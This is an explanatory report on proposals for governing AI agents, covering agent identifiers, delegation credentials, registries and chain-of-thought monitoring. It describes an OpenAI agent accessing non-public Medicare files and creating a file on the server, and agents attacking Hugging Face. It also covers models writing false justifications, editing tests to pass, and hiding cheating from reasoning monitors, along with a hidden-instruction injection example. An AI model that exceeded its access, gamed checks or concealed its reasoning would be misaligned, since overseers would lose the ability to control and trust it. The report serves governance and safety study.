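# Proposals for governing AI agents, and what each assumes an agent is

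## What an AI agent is, who stands behind it, and where the proposals came from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a complex goal by planning and acting with limited direct supervision. Most agents today are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as opening a web page, running code, sending an email or paying for something. For example, an agent may book the flights for a holiday as well as write the itinerary, which is all a chatbot would do.

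Governing agents means setting limits on those actions and deciding who is responsible for them. Legal scholars have written about artificial agents for more than thirty years, but most current proposals date from 2023 or later, when companies began to connect language models to tools. The proposals come from a fairly small circle of AI companies, research institutes and law faculties whose members cite one another and sometimes write together. They still rest on quite different assumptions about what an agent is, and those assumptions affect where each proposal works.

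### A matter of degree

In December 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper defines "agenticness" as how well a system can reach complicated goals in complicated surroundings, adapting as it goes, with only light human supervision. It leaves the category "agent" loosely defined.

It has four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has more of it than a classifier that only sorts those questions by subject. Environmental complexity is how many fields, parties and outside tools the setting involves, and over how long a time. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than a program that plays only chess.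 Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. The white paper ranks human customer-service staff above automated systems that follow fixed rules. Independent execution is how far the system reliably reaches its goals without a human stepping in. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more of it than a car that needs a driver throughout.

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line on these scales at which a system becomes an agent. A system can also be high on one scale and low on another. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, achieved a very hard goal without help, but only in chess. A system can move up the scales without retraining. Access to a browser helps a language model adapt, and the ability to run code lets it do more without help. None of this implies consciousness, a human-like manner or a body, and many purely digital systems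 are more agentic in this sense than most robots.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they put more weight on acting directly in the world. A system that only answers hard legal questions scores well on OpenAI's first scale but has little agency on theirs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article, draws a sharper line between generative AI systems, which it treats as tools, and agents, which it calls "actors". A sharp line is convenient for lawyers because a duty either applies or doesn't. The graded view is more accurate, though, because the same model can quickly gain agency if someone gives it a browser and a payment card. Since that view doesn't set a threshold for what counts as an agent, any rule that covers every AI agent has to get one from elsewhere.

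Autonomy is also easy to confuse with skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes how independently an agent acts from how well it performs on tests, but finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests.

Figures from late 2026 show a gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and what they do in real work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, the strongest models can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed on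 their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) repeats the company's caveat that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, with two thirds of researchers running four or more agents at once at peak times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents do in practice. Both sets of figures can be right, since Faisal also reports that no model met METR's threshold on work that calls for judgment. How long an agent runs is also weak evidence of how much work it does. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and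 Andriushchenko, 2026), agents were asked to work for set periods, and in 14 of 158 reviewed runs of the Astra model, the agent put itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished.

### Developer, deployer, user and third party

In the white paper's scheme, the developer trains the model, which broadly determines what the larger system can do. The deployer builds and runs the product on top of the model. It writes the standing instructions (the system prompt), connects the tools and provides an interface for users. The user starts the agent and gives it a task. Third parties are everyone else the agent deals with, such as the shop that takes its order or the person who receives its email.

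One company often fills several of these roles and may share a role with other companies. In Shavit and colleagues' example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the model, OpenAI and the app's maker share the role of deployer, and the customer who needs a meeting is the user.

They use an example to show why the roles matter. A user who is not in Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following users' requests. The deployer could have stopped the assistant from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system commonly known to be unreliable. The airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket.

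Each of these parties could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others, and in the worst case the loss falls on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent it. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on a baseline of good practice for each role, so that after an accident people can ask who fell short of it. They also want at least one person or legal entity, and not just an AI system, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The division of responsibility would still vary, since more may rest on the doctor when a diagnostic agent is used in a hospital, and more on the company when it sells the same agent as a consumer app.

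The airline is in a weaker position than the example suggests, because it receives only a request for a ticket and knows nothing about the cheesecake. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool or service sees only those that concern its own service.

### What "the agent" can refer to

"The assistant" in that story sounds like one thing. At least five different things could go by the name.

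A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Assistants from many companies may run on the same weights. Chan and colleagues do not count a model by itself as an agent.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it has to work from). One instance handles the cheesecake order, while another books travel for a different customer. Two instances of the same system can have different tools and behave differently because their prompts differ.

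The deployed system is the model plus its prompt, tools, memory and harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the software that runs the control loop and carries out the model's tool calls, so that the model can keep acting without a human in between. Kolt describes this whole system when he explains how agents work, and researchers who compare agents often use it as their unit too. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a shared survival game, counts a language model plus its harness as one complete agent and runs all fourteen contestants on the same harness.

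A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or appoints to do part of its task. AutoGPT, an early and not especially reliable agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, could already start subagents. According to Chan and colleagues, an agent may do this by calling copies of itself through the interface that human programmers use, or by training, adapting or programming a different system.

A swarm is many instances or subagents working on one task at the same time. Four agents that split one job between them form a small swarm, but four agents working on unrelated jobs do not.

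The remedies for the plane ticket apply to different units. Retraining changes the model's weights, which affects every product that adopts the new version. An approval step changes one deployed system. A user who withholds a credit card restrains a single instance. If an instance passes the shopping to a subagent, the approval step has to cover the subagent too.

### From seven practices to agency law

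The white paper's main contribution is a list of seven practices, which its authors offer as building blocks for the shared baseline:

1. Evaluating suitability for the task: the deployer or the user tests whether the agent does the intended job reliably in the conditions where it will run.
2. Constraining the action space and requiring approval: the deployer or the user blocks some actions outright and makes others wait for a human's consent.
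3. Setting default behaviours: the developer builds in common-sense assumptions for cases where the user has given no instruction, for instance that people would rather not spend money.
4. Legibility of agent activity: the deployer shows the user what the agent did, along with the reasoning text it produced on the way.
5. Automatic monitoring: a second AI system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and checks them against the user's goals.
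6. Attributability: each instance carries a unique identifier that leads back to the user and to other accountable parties.
7. Interruptibility: the user can shut the agent down at any time, including any subagents it has started.

An approval step, or the default against spending, would probably have prevented the plane ticket purchase. With an identifier, the airline would at most have known that software was buying the ticket and for whom. The authors attach open questions to every practice and concede that all seven together cannot fully contain the risks of even 2023's systems. None of the seven addresses attackers who hijack an agent, which the authors expected to be a significant problem.

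Several of the practices depend on information that few people outside the deploying companies have. Chan and colleagues (2024) call it "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examine three kinds of measure that would provide it. Agent identifiers show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity while it runs, so that someone can step in. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for investigators to consult afterwards.

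Chan and colleagues focus on agents in use, including those that a company runs only internally, because tests before release do not account for what users and deployers later connect to a system. The measures they propose are comparable to the performance reviews and audits that employers and shareholders have long used to keep track of the people who act for them. However, Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption. If agents handle a large part of someone's affairs, a detailed record of the agents is close to a detailed record of that person.

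Kolt and other researchers made it clearer how little outsiders knew when they compiled the AI Agent Index, a public database of 67 agents. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports that most developers released code and documentation, but fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported a safety evaluation by outsiders.

Kolt, who also co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, draws on two older sources of ideas about delegation. One is economists' theory of what goes wrong when people delegate work. The other is agency law, the rules common-law courts have developed for relationships in which one party acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. He takes from these four problems that also apply to AI agents. The agent may have information that its principal lacks, the limits of its authority may be unclear, it may fail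 to serve the principal's interests, and it may hand the work on to someone or something else.

The usual remedies are rewards, supervision and penalties, but Kolt doubts that they will work on software that acts very quickly and earns no salary. He proposes three principles to replace or supplement them: inclusivity, meaning that agents should respect the interests of society as well as those of their users; visibility; and liability shared among those who design, operate and use agents. Other writers agree that agency law must change before it can fit AI agents, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field. Kolt uses that law as an "analytic lens" and does not ask whether courts should apply it directly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an instrument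 of the person who uses it.

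## Identifying agents: labels, credentials and registries

If an AI agent is legally an instrument of whoever uses it, anyone it harms must first find that user, or at least the company that runs the agent. The airline in the cheesecake story can't identify either one from the request alone. Agent identifiers can help, though they differ in how much they reveal.

### From a bare notice to an agent card

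At a minimum, an identifier shows that software is acting. Chan and colleagues compare this with existing laws that require bots to disclose themselves, but they want identifiers to cover actions as well as words and pictures. A watermark, which is a pattern hidden in an image or text, can show that a picture is machine-made, though a determined user can often remove it. The purchase of a plane ticket can't be watermarked, but the deployer could add a line to the header, the block of technical details that accompanies every request to a website. The airline could then hold the ticket until a human confirms the order, but it still wouldn't know whom to contact about the agent.

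An identifier for the particular instance solves this indirectly. The identifier might be a meaningless string of digits, but if the deployer records which user started which instance, the airline can report the digits and the deployer can look up the user. Two shops with similar complaints could also find out that they had dealt with the same instance.

The fullest kind of identifier comes with a set of facts that Chan and colleagues call an agent card. Some of these facts describe the underlying system, such as its training methods, test results and past incidents. Others cover the goal and permissions the user gave this particular instance, the tools it can reach, and whether a person or another agent started it. The card can also name the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and whoever supplies the computers. In Chan and colleagues' account, a regulator that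 receives reports of an agent running financial scams would take the identifier from the transactions, find the matching card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Not every message needs a label. A rule could require labels on all purchases, but on requests for computing power only above a certain amount. It would also have to specify who can see the label. For a bank payment, that could be the bank, the recipient, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination of them. A shop may only need to know that someone is accountable for the payment, while the bank probably needs to know who.

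### Who issues an identifier, and what stops forgery

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the deployer, which runs the agent, attaches the identifier with the developer's help. Websites and other services check identifiers and may refuse an agent that has none or whose card shows weak security.

A plain line of text in a header is easy to fake. The usual remedy is a digital signature. The issuer signs the identifier with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In Google's A2A, a protocol through which agents find and talk to one another, each agent publishes an Agent Card at a standard web address and can sign it. The card gives the agent's name, its skills and the way to authenticate with it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research up to April 2026, points out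 that these cards are self-declared. The signature ties the card to a publisher, but no independent party has checked whether its contents are true.

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify identifiers, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit whose free, automatic certificates helped make encrypted web connections normal. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not whether the shop there delivers its goods. An equally cheap certificate for agents would probably prove that someone controls a key, but not much about the agent.

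Another safeguard is to inspect the running software before giving it a credential. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, as the most mature option for authentication. Its reference software, SPIRE, checks the account a program runs under, the software package it came from and details of the machine, and issues a credential only if these match what the operator has registered. A rogue program on the same computer therefore can't get another program's credential just by requesting it. The payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production together with related standards.

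In one industry survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. If ten agents share a key, no one can tell from the key which of them took a particular action.

### A delegation credential, step by step

A delegation credential shows whom an agent acts for and what it may do on their behalf, such as book a flight to Lisbon for no more than $600. Most current designs build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account with another without sharing a password.

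The user signs in to an authorisation server, which issues credentials, and approves three permissions: search for flights, buy one ticket, and spend at most $600. The server then issues a token, a piece of data that represents this approval. The spending limit may cause trouble, because OAuth has no standard mapping between its permissions and what an agent can do.

If the agent used the user's token, the airline would see only the user. Otsuka and colleagues describe a better arrangement from the OpenID Foundation, a body that maintains login standards. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the server and receives a new token in exchange. The new token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the airline can tell whether the user made a purchase or an agent made it for them.

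The agent then sends the new token to the airline with its order. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, but a standard called DPoP ties the token to a private key that stays with the agent. The agent signs each request with that key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without the key.

Before the airline sells the ticket, its software checks that it trusts the server that issued the token, that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers purchases, and that the agent's signature matches the right key. If the cheapest fare is $650, the agent needs fresh consent, perhaps hours after the user has closed the app. Another OpenID standard, CIBA, lets the server request this consent by sending a prompt to the user's phone. That works for one ticket, but Otsuka and colleagues don't think it can keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make.

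If the agent also appoints a subagent to compare fares, the subagent should receive a credential that lets it search but not buy. This follows a general principle that specialists call scope attenuation, under which permissions may shrink at each handover but never grow. The principle is hard to enforce with today's standards. No widely deployed token format records the whole chain of handovers in a way that a website can verify, and websites lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one token allows its holder to "book travel" and the next allows its holder to "purchase flights", the airline's software cannot reliably determine whether the authority has narrowed.

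According to Otsuka and colleagues, by the third or fourth handover no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what. The AIMS draft, submitted to a working group of the internet standards body IETF, would bind each agent's credential to the agent's owner, whether a person or an organisation, but its security section was still marked "TODO" in April 2026.

Finally, the user may want to revoke an agent's access. Even after that, websites may keep accepting a short-lived token until it expires. With a protocol called CAEP, the server can alert websites that subscribe to its signals as soon as it withdraws access. Another design keeps the real credential in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to it, which the user can cancel to end the agent's access. A subagent's access can be revoked only if somebody knows the subagent exists. When Chan and colleagues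 wrote in 2024, no method existed for determining whether an agent had created one.

### Registries for agents

The airline can read the agent's credential because the agent presented it. A person who loses money to an agent may have no credential, or only a string of digits. A registry gives that person somewhere to look the agent up.

Company registers are one model for agent registries. A state gives each company a number and records its name, official address and usually its directors, so that anyone with a claim against the company knows where to send it. Registration doesn't guarantee that the company is honest or solvent. An entry for an agent could list only a number, the deployer's name, an address for complaints, and the person or company that accepts responsibility.

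Securities registration requires more disclosure. In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must generally first file a statement about its business, finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission reviews the disclosure without judging whether the shares are a good investment, and investors can sue over false statements. If agents were registered this way, a deployer would file much of the information on Chan and colleagues' agent card before release and update it after important changes. Outsiders would learn more about the agent, but registration would cost the deployer more, and the filing could go out of date the next time someone changed the prompt.

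Financial regulation also offers a model for exempting small users. Chan and colleagues describe how the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold, so that it can add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. An agent registry could set a similar threshold and exempt someone whose agent books two holidays a year.

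Both kinds of register suit entities that last for years and number in the thousands or millions. They suit agent instances poorly, because one configuration of an agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, some of which finish within seconds. It would be better for a public registry to list the deployer and the deployed system, and for the deployer to keep its own records of individual instances. The Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, similarly recommends that organisations keep an internal registry in which every credential has an owner of record. Governments have begun to ask for registries too. China keeps a filing for each registered public-facing AI service, and Singapore tells organisations in its guidance to maintain a registry of trusted agents.

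### Why attribution deters

Knowing who ran an agent helps victims recover their losses. It may also prevent losses, because an operator who expects to pay for them has a reason to be careful.

In a hypothetical case, an agent will cause $100,000 of harm unless its operator spends $20,000 on a precaution that would prevent it. If there is a 90% chance that someone traces the harm to the operator, who then pays in full, the operator's expected liability is 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000, so buying the precaution makes sense. If the chance of tracing falls to 10%, the expected liability is only $10,000, which is less than the precaution costs. Society would still benefit from the precaution, since it prevents $100,000 of harm for $20,000, but the operator stops buying it once the chance of tracing drops below 20%.

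A court could in principle make up for this with higher damages. At a 10% chance of tracing, it would have to award ten times the harm, or $1 million, to restore the full incentive. Many operators couldn't pay that. Identifiers have the same limit, because even successful tracing won't make liability a deterrent for an empty shell company or a user with no savings. A registry could therefore require proof of insurance.

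The calculation concerns the operator, not the agent, so it avoids Kolt's doubt about whether penalties can influence software. In the example, being hard to trace saves the operator $80,000 in expected liability. Operators whose agents do the most damage save the most this way, so they are likely to refuse an identifier.

### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how tracing worked when the operator did it. In June an experimental model inside OpenAI was asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute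 of Health and Welfare. Then, around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. The agent obtained both public and non-public files.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare access. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and OpenAI began searching billions of its past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and almost twelve weeks after the access occurred.

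The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained of OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the access. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to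 members of parliament.

Part of what the agent did is still disputed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around" blocks. However, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

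Both accounts may be partly right. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI described a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and said that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. An open address may explain how the agent got in, but creating a file goes beyond following the site's directions. OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the model had accessed.

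An identifier on the agent's requests could have led Services Australia to OpenAI in June, but only if someone had looked at those requests. The portal didn't require credentials, so it would have had no reason to turn away an agent without them. A rule for commercial products would have missed this agent, because OpenAI was running it in its own training and evaluation, not for a customer. Once OpenAI came forward, responsibility was easy to assign because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Until then, the chance of tracing the access depended mostly on whether OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. That makes deterrence weak, because the company that might have to pay largely controls the chance of being found out.

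### Privacy, friction and refusal

Identifiers create a privacy problem. If an agent shows the same label to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three can combine what they know about its user. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers. They suggest most parties should see only totals or records without names. An investigator who needs a name would have to show a compelling reason, obtain an independent adjudicator's approval, or both.

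An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing what the credential contains or letting different sites link its visits. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a record remains of when each check took place and who asked for it. In a company with thousands of agents, those records together show in detail what the company is doing. Investigators need to link events to work out what happened, but privacy depends on keeping those events unlinked. Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that meets both needs.

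Identifiers for agents can also cause problems for people who don't use agents. An agent that a site turns away could visit the site's ordinary pages and behave like a human visitor. The site might respond by making visitors pass more tests to prove they are human or show identity documents, which agents may learn to forge or steal. These checks may be justified for risky transactions, as banks already check their customers' identities. They would be a serious drawback for a public statistics portal, which is meant to be open to anyone. Chan and colleagues would like people to be able to prove they are human without revealing who they are, but treat this as an open problem.

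Some operators will refuse identifiers. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, with no deployer to attach a label. Chan and colleagues see two remaining points of control. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents for proof that they have visibility measures in place, and banks or shops could refuse requests from unidentified agents. A refusal affects only agents that need something from the party refusing. It may stop an unidentified agent from paying for a flight, but it does little about one that reads an open website or exploits a security flaw.

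Strict checks can also backfire. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees whose agents do legitimate work but lack company credentials. When the company's systems block these agents, the employees move them to unapproved services where nobody monitors them. Small organisations and hobbyists face a similar barrier, because it takes staff and money to issue and renew credentials and to check them in large numbers. The requirement may therefore exclude trustworthy operators because they are poor. Users could also come to depend on a few certified deployers, even if none offers a good agent in their language.

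Chan and colleagues therefore lean towards voluntary standards, free software for adding identifiers, and requirements that begin with dangerous tools and large businesses. They also suggest that courts and regulators could consider compliance when deciding how much a user who runs their own agent should pay in damages. In the invented example, an identifier makes the operator easier to trace, so the discount on damages would have to be large enough to offset that risk. It might persuade a careful operator with something to lose, but not a criminal who doesn't expect to be caught.

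### What a credential labels

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things an identifier may label. Three correspond roughly to the model's weights, the deployed system and the running instance. The fourth is a grant of authority, which any of the other three can hold.

| What it labels | Typical form | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A model card, or a digital fingerprint of the weights | Until retraining | Which product or user the model is serving |
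| The configured agent, with its prompt and tools | An agent card, or a fingerprint of the prompt | A session or a task | Which copy is acting |
| The running program | A short-lived certificate | As long as the program runs | What the program will do next |
| The delegated authority | An OAuth token | Until it expires or the user revokes it | Whether the agent will use it as the user meant |

Under one proposal in the survey, the identity document contains a fingerprint of the model and the software version, so any modification invalidates the identity. A website can then tell exactly which model it is dealing with, but every routine update requires a new identity. An identifier for the deployer would stay valid after an update, but the website couldn't tell from it that anything had changed. Hundreds of instances may also present the same credential unless special hardware ties it to one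 of them.

None of the four shows what the agent will do. Suppose the agent looking for a flight to Lisbon opens a page with hidden instructions to buy a worthless ticket for $590. If the agent obeys, its token is still genuine, its signature still matches and the price is within the limit. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an agent. They hope that future credentials will also include claims about the agent's intent, and they propose withdrawing a credential automatically when the agent behaves oddly.

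A driving licence has the same limit, since it doesn't show how its holder will drive on a given day. It is still useful because drivers' habits are fairly stable and drivers fear a fine or a ban. An agent's behaviour, however, can change as soon as it reads a new page, and any penalty falls on someone else. An agent with a valid credential can also go wrong without an attacker. The assistant that bought the plane ticket to Japan could have held a valid credential from a user who had allowed it to spend money.

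## Making an agent's reasoning readable

A valid credential can show that an agent had permission to buy a $590 ticket, but not why it chose that ticket. Agents built on language models usually leave some evidence of why, because they write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and several proposals for governing agents depend on people being able to read it.

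### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of calculations, called layers, and picks a likely continuation. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. This lets the model write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person uses scrap paper.

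Developers train "reasoning models" to write out their reasoning at length. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The company that runs the model decides how much of the reasoning text anyone else sees.

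When an agent looks for a flight to Lisbon, its chain of thought might include the user's $600 limit, a $540 fare with two changes, a $590 direct flight, and a decision to book the direct flight. The harness would then buy the ticket.

One of the seven practices Shavit and colleagues listed in 2023 is showing this text to users. Users who read it may notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal, and can work out afterwards what went wrong. In the cheesecake case, a line about flying to Japan for ingredients would have warned the user before the purchase, if the user was watching. Shavit and colleagues also suggested showing what the agent receives from tools and other agents, which could expose an outsider's attempt to manipulate it.

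The proposal required little extra work because the text already existed. But it came with a warning that it could create a false sense of security, since early research had found that models sometimes don't rely on their chains of thought.

### Readable, disclosed and faithful

People who call for transparent reasoning may want the reasoning to be in natural language, to be visible to someone outside the company, or to be true. An agent's reasoning can meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

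Today's models mostly reason in natural language, but a model could instead carry its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The reasoning might be good, but no user could read it. Shavit and colleagues asked whether all of an agent's reasoning, including its messages to other agents, should have to be in natural language so that people can audit it.

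How much of an agent's reasoning to disclose depends on who needs it. A user needs enough to catch a mistake, a deployer needs enough to repair the product, and an auditor may need enough to reconstruct an incident months later. Outside investigators read chains of thought when they examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, led the inquiry and said it would have been much harder without them (Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar*, 2026).

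Faithfulness is how accurately the text reflects what produced the action. Suppose a travel site puts the fare that earns it the highest commission at the top of its results, and the agent tends to pick the first result. If the agent writes that it chose the fare for its short journey time, the user can read the explanation without learning that the fare's position led to the choice.

A regulator can check fairly easily whether an agent's reasoning is in English and whether the company hands it over. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the reasoning is faithful, because a false explanation can look just like a true one.

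### Tests with planted hints

In the most common experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint pointing to a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), by Zaman and Srivastava, the hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours that option. The researchers count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably made the difference there. The faithfulness score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

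For example, if a hint changes the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 50/200 = 25%. The other 800 questions don't count. A few of the 200 switches may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a test of this kind in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints. A false argument is more worrying than an omission because a reader who checks it may become more confident in a wrong answer.

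Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of option C, and the chain of thought might record those arguments accurately. A model could also mention the professor without being influenced. They tested three small models, two Llama and one Gemma, on questions that take several steps to answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

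So the 25% figure probably understates how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was genuine. But the omission still matters to users. If an agent bought a ticket because of a sentence on a web page, its user needs to know that, even if the agent went on to find real advantages in the ticket.

Another method is to cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same with half the reasoning removed, the model probably didn't need that half. *Lie to Me* (2026), a March paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, reviews such tests on Claude models and reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That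 comparison used one set of questions and only one kind of hint, an opinion that might lead the model to agree.

All of these results come from question-answering, where researchers know which answer the hint favours. An agent that works on a task for two hours reads thousands of sentences that might influence it, and nobody has planted or listed them.

### Monitorability, and the 2025 position paper

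A safety team may not need to know every cause of an action if it can tell that the agent is about to do harm. In December 2025, OpenAI defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. If a chain of thought leaves out why the agent prefers morning flights but states that it will charge the wrong person's card, it is incomplete but still very useful for catching fraud. *Lie to Me* describes the opposite case, in which models appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

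*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) proposes two measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can rate both from a standard prompt, so a developer could track them through training with little effort. Neither measure establishes that the model used the written reasoning.

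The most influential statement on the subject is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argue that reading a model's reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave is a real opportunity, but that it will miss some misbehaviour and that ordinary development decisions could destroy it. They ask developers to consider how such decisions affect monitorability. Because it is a position paper, its weight comes from its arguments and from the fact that researchers at competing companies signed it.

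The best argument for optimism is that a model has to write out some of its reasoning to do hard tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it produces the next token. If a plan requires more steps than that, the model has to put intermediate results into the text, where someone can read them. But a harmful plan simple enough to work out within that limit needn't appear in the text.

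In December 2025, the evidence seemed to support this. OpenAI found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter over training and monitorability fell.

### Why training can weaken the signal

Suppose a developer finds that a coding agent sometimes cheats by editing the tests its program is supposed to pass, and writes in its chain of thought that it is doing so. The developer could add a penalty for such thoughts. The reward would then be:

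reward = score for the result − penalty for the chain of thought

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if its chain of thought mentions cheating. An agent that cheats and mentions it gets 0.5, one that works honestly but fails gets 0, and one that cheats without mentioning it gets 1. So when honest work fails, the penalty meant to stop cheating mostly rewards the agent for leaving the cheating out of its chain of thought.

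The usual answer is to hide the chain of thought from the grader. The reward then depends only on the result, so training does not directly reward reasoning for looking good. The developer can still read the reasoning to find problems, but has to fix them another way, such as by protecting the tests. In September 2026, OpenAI said its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

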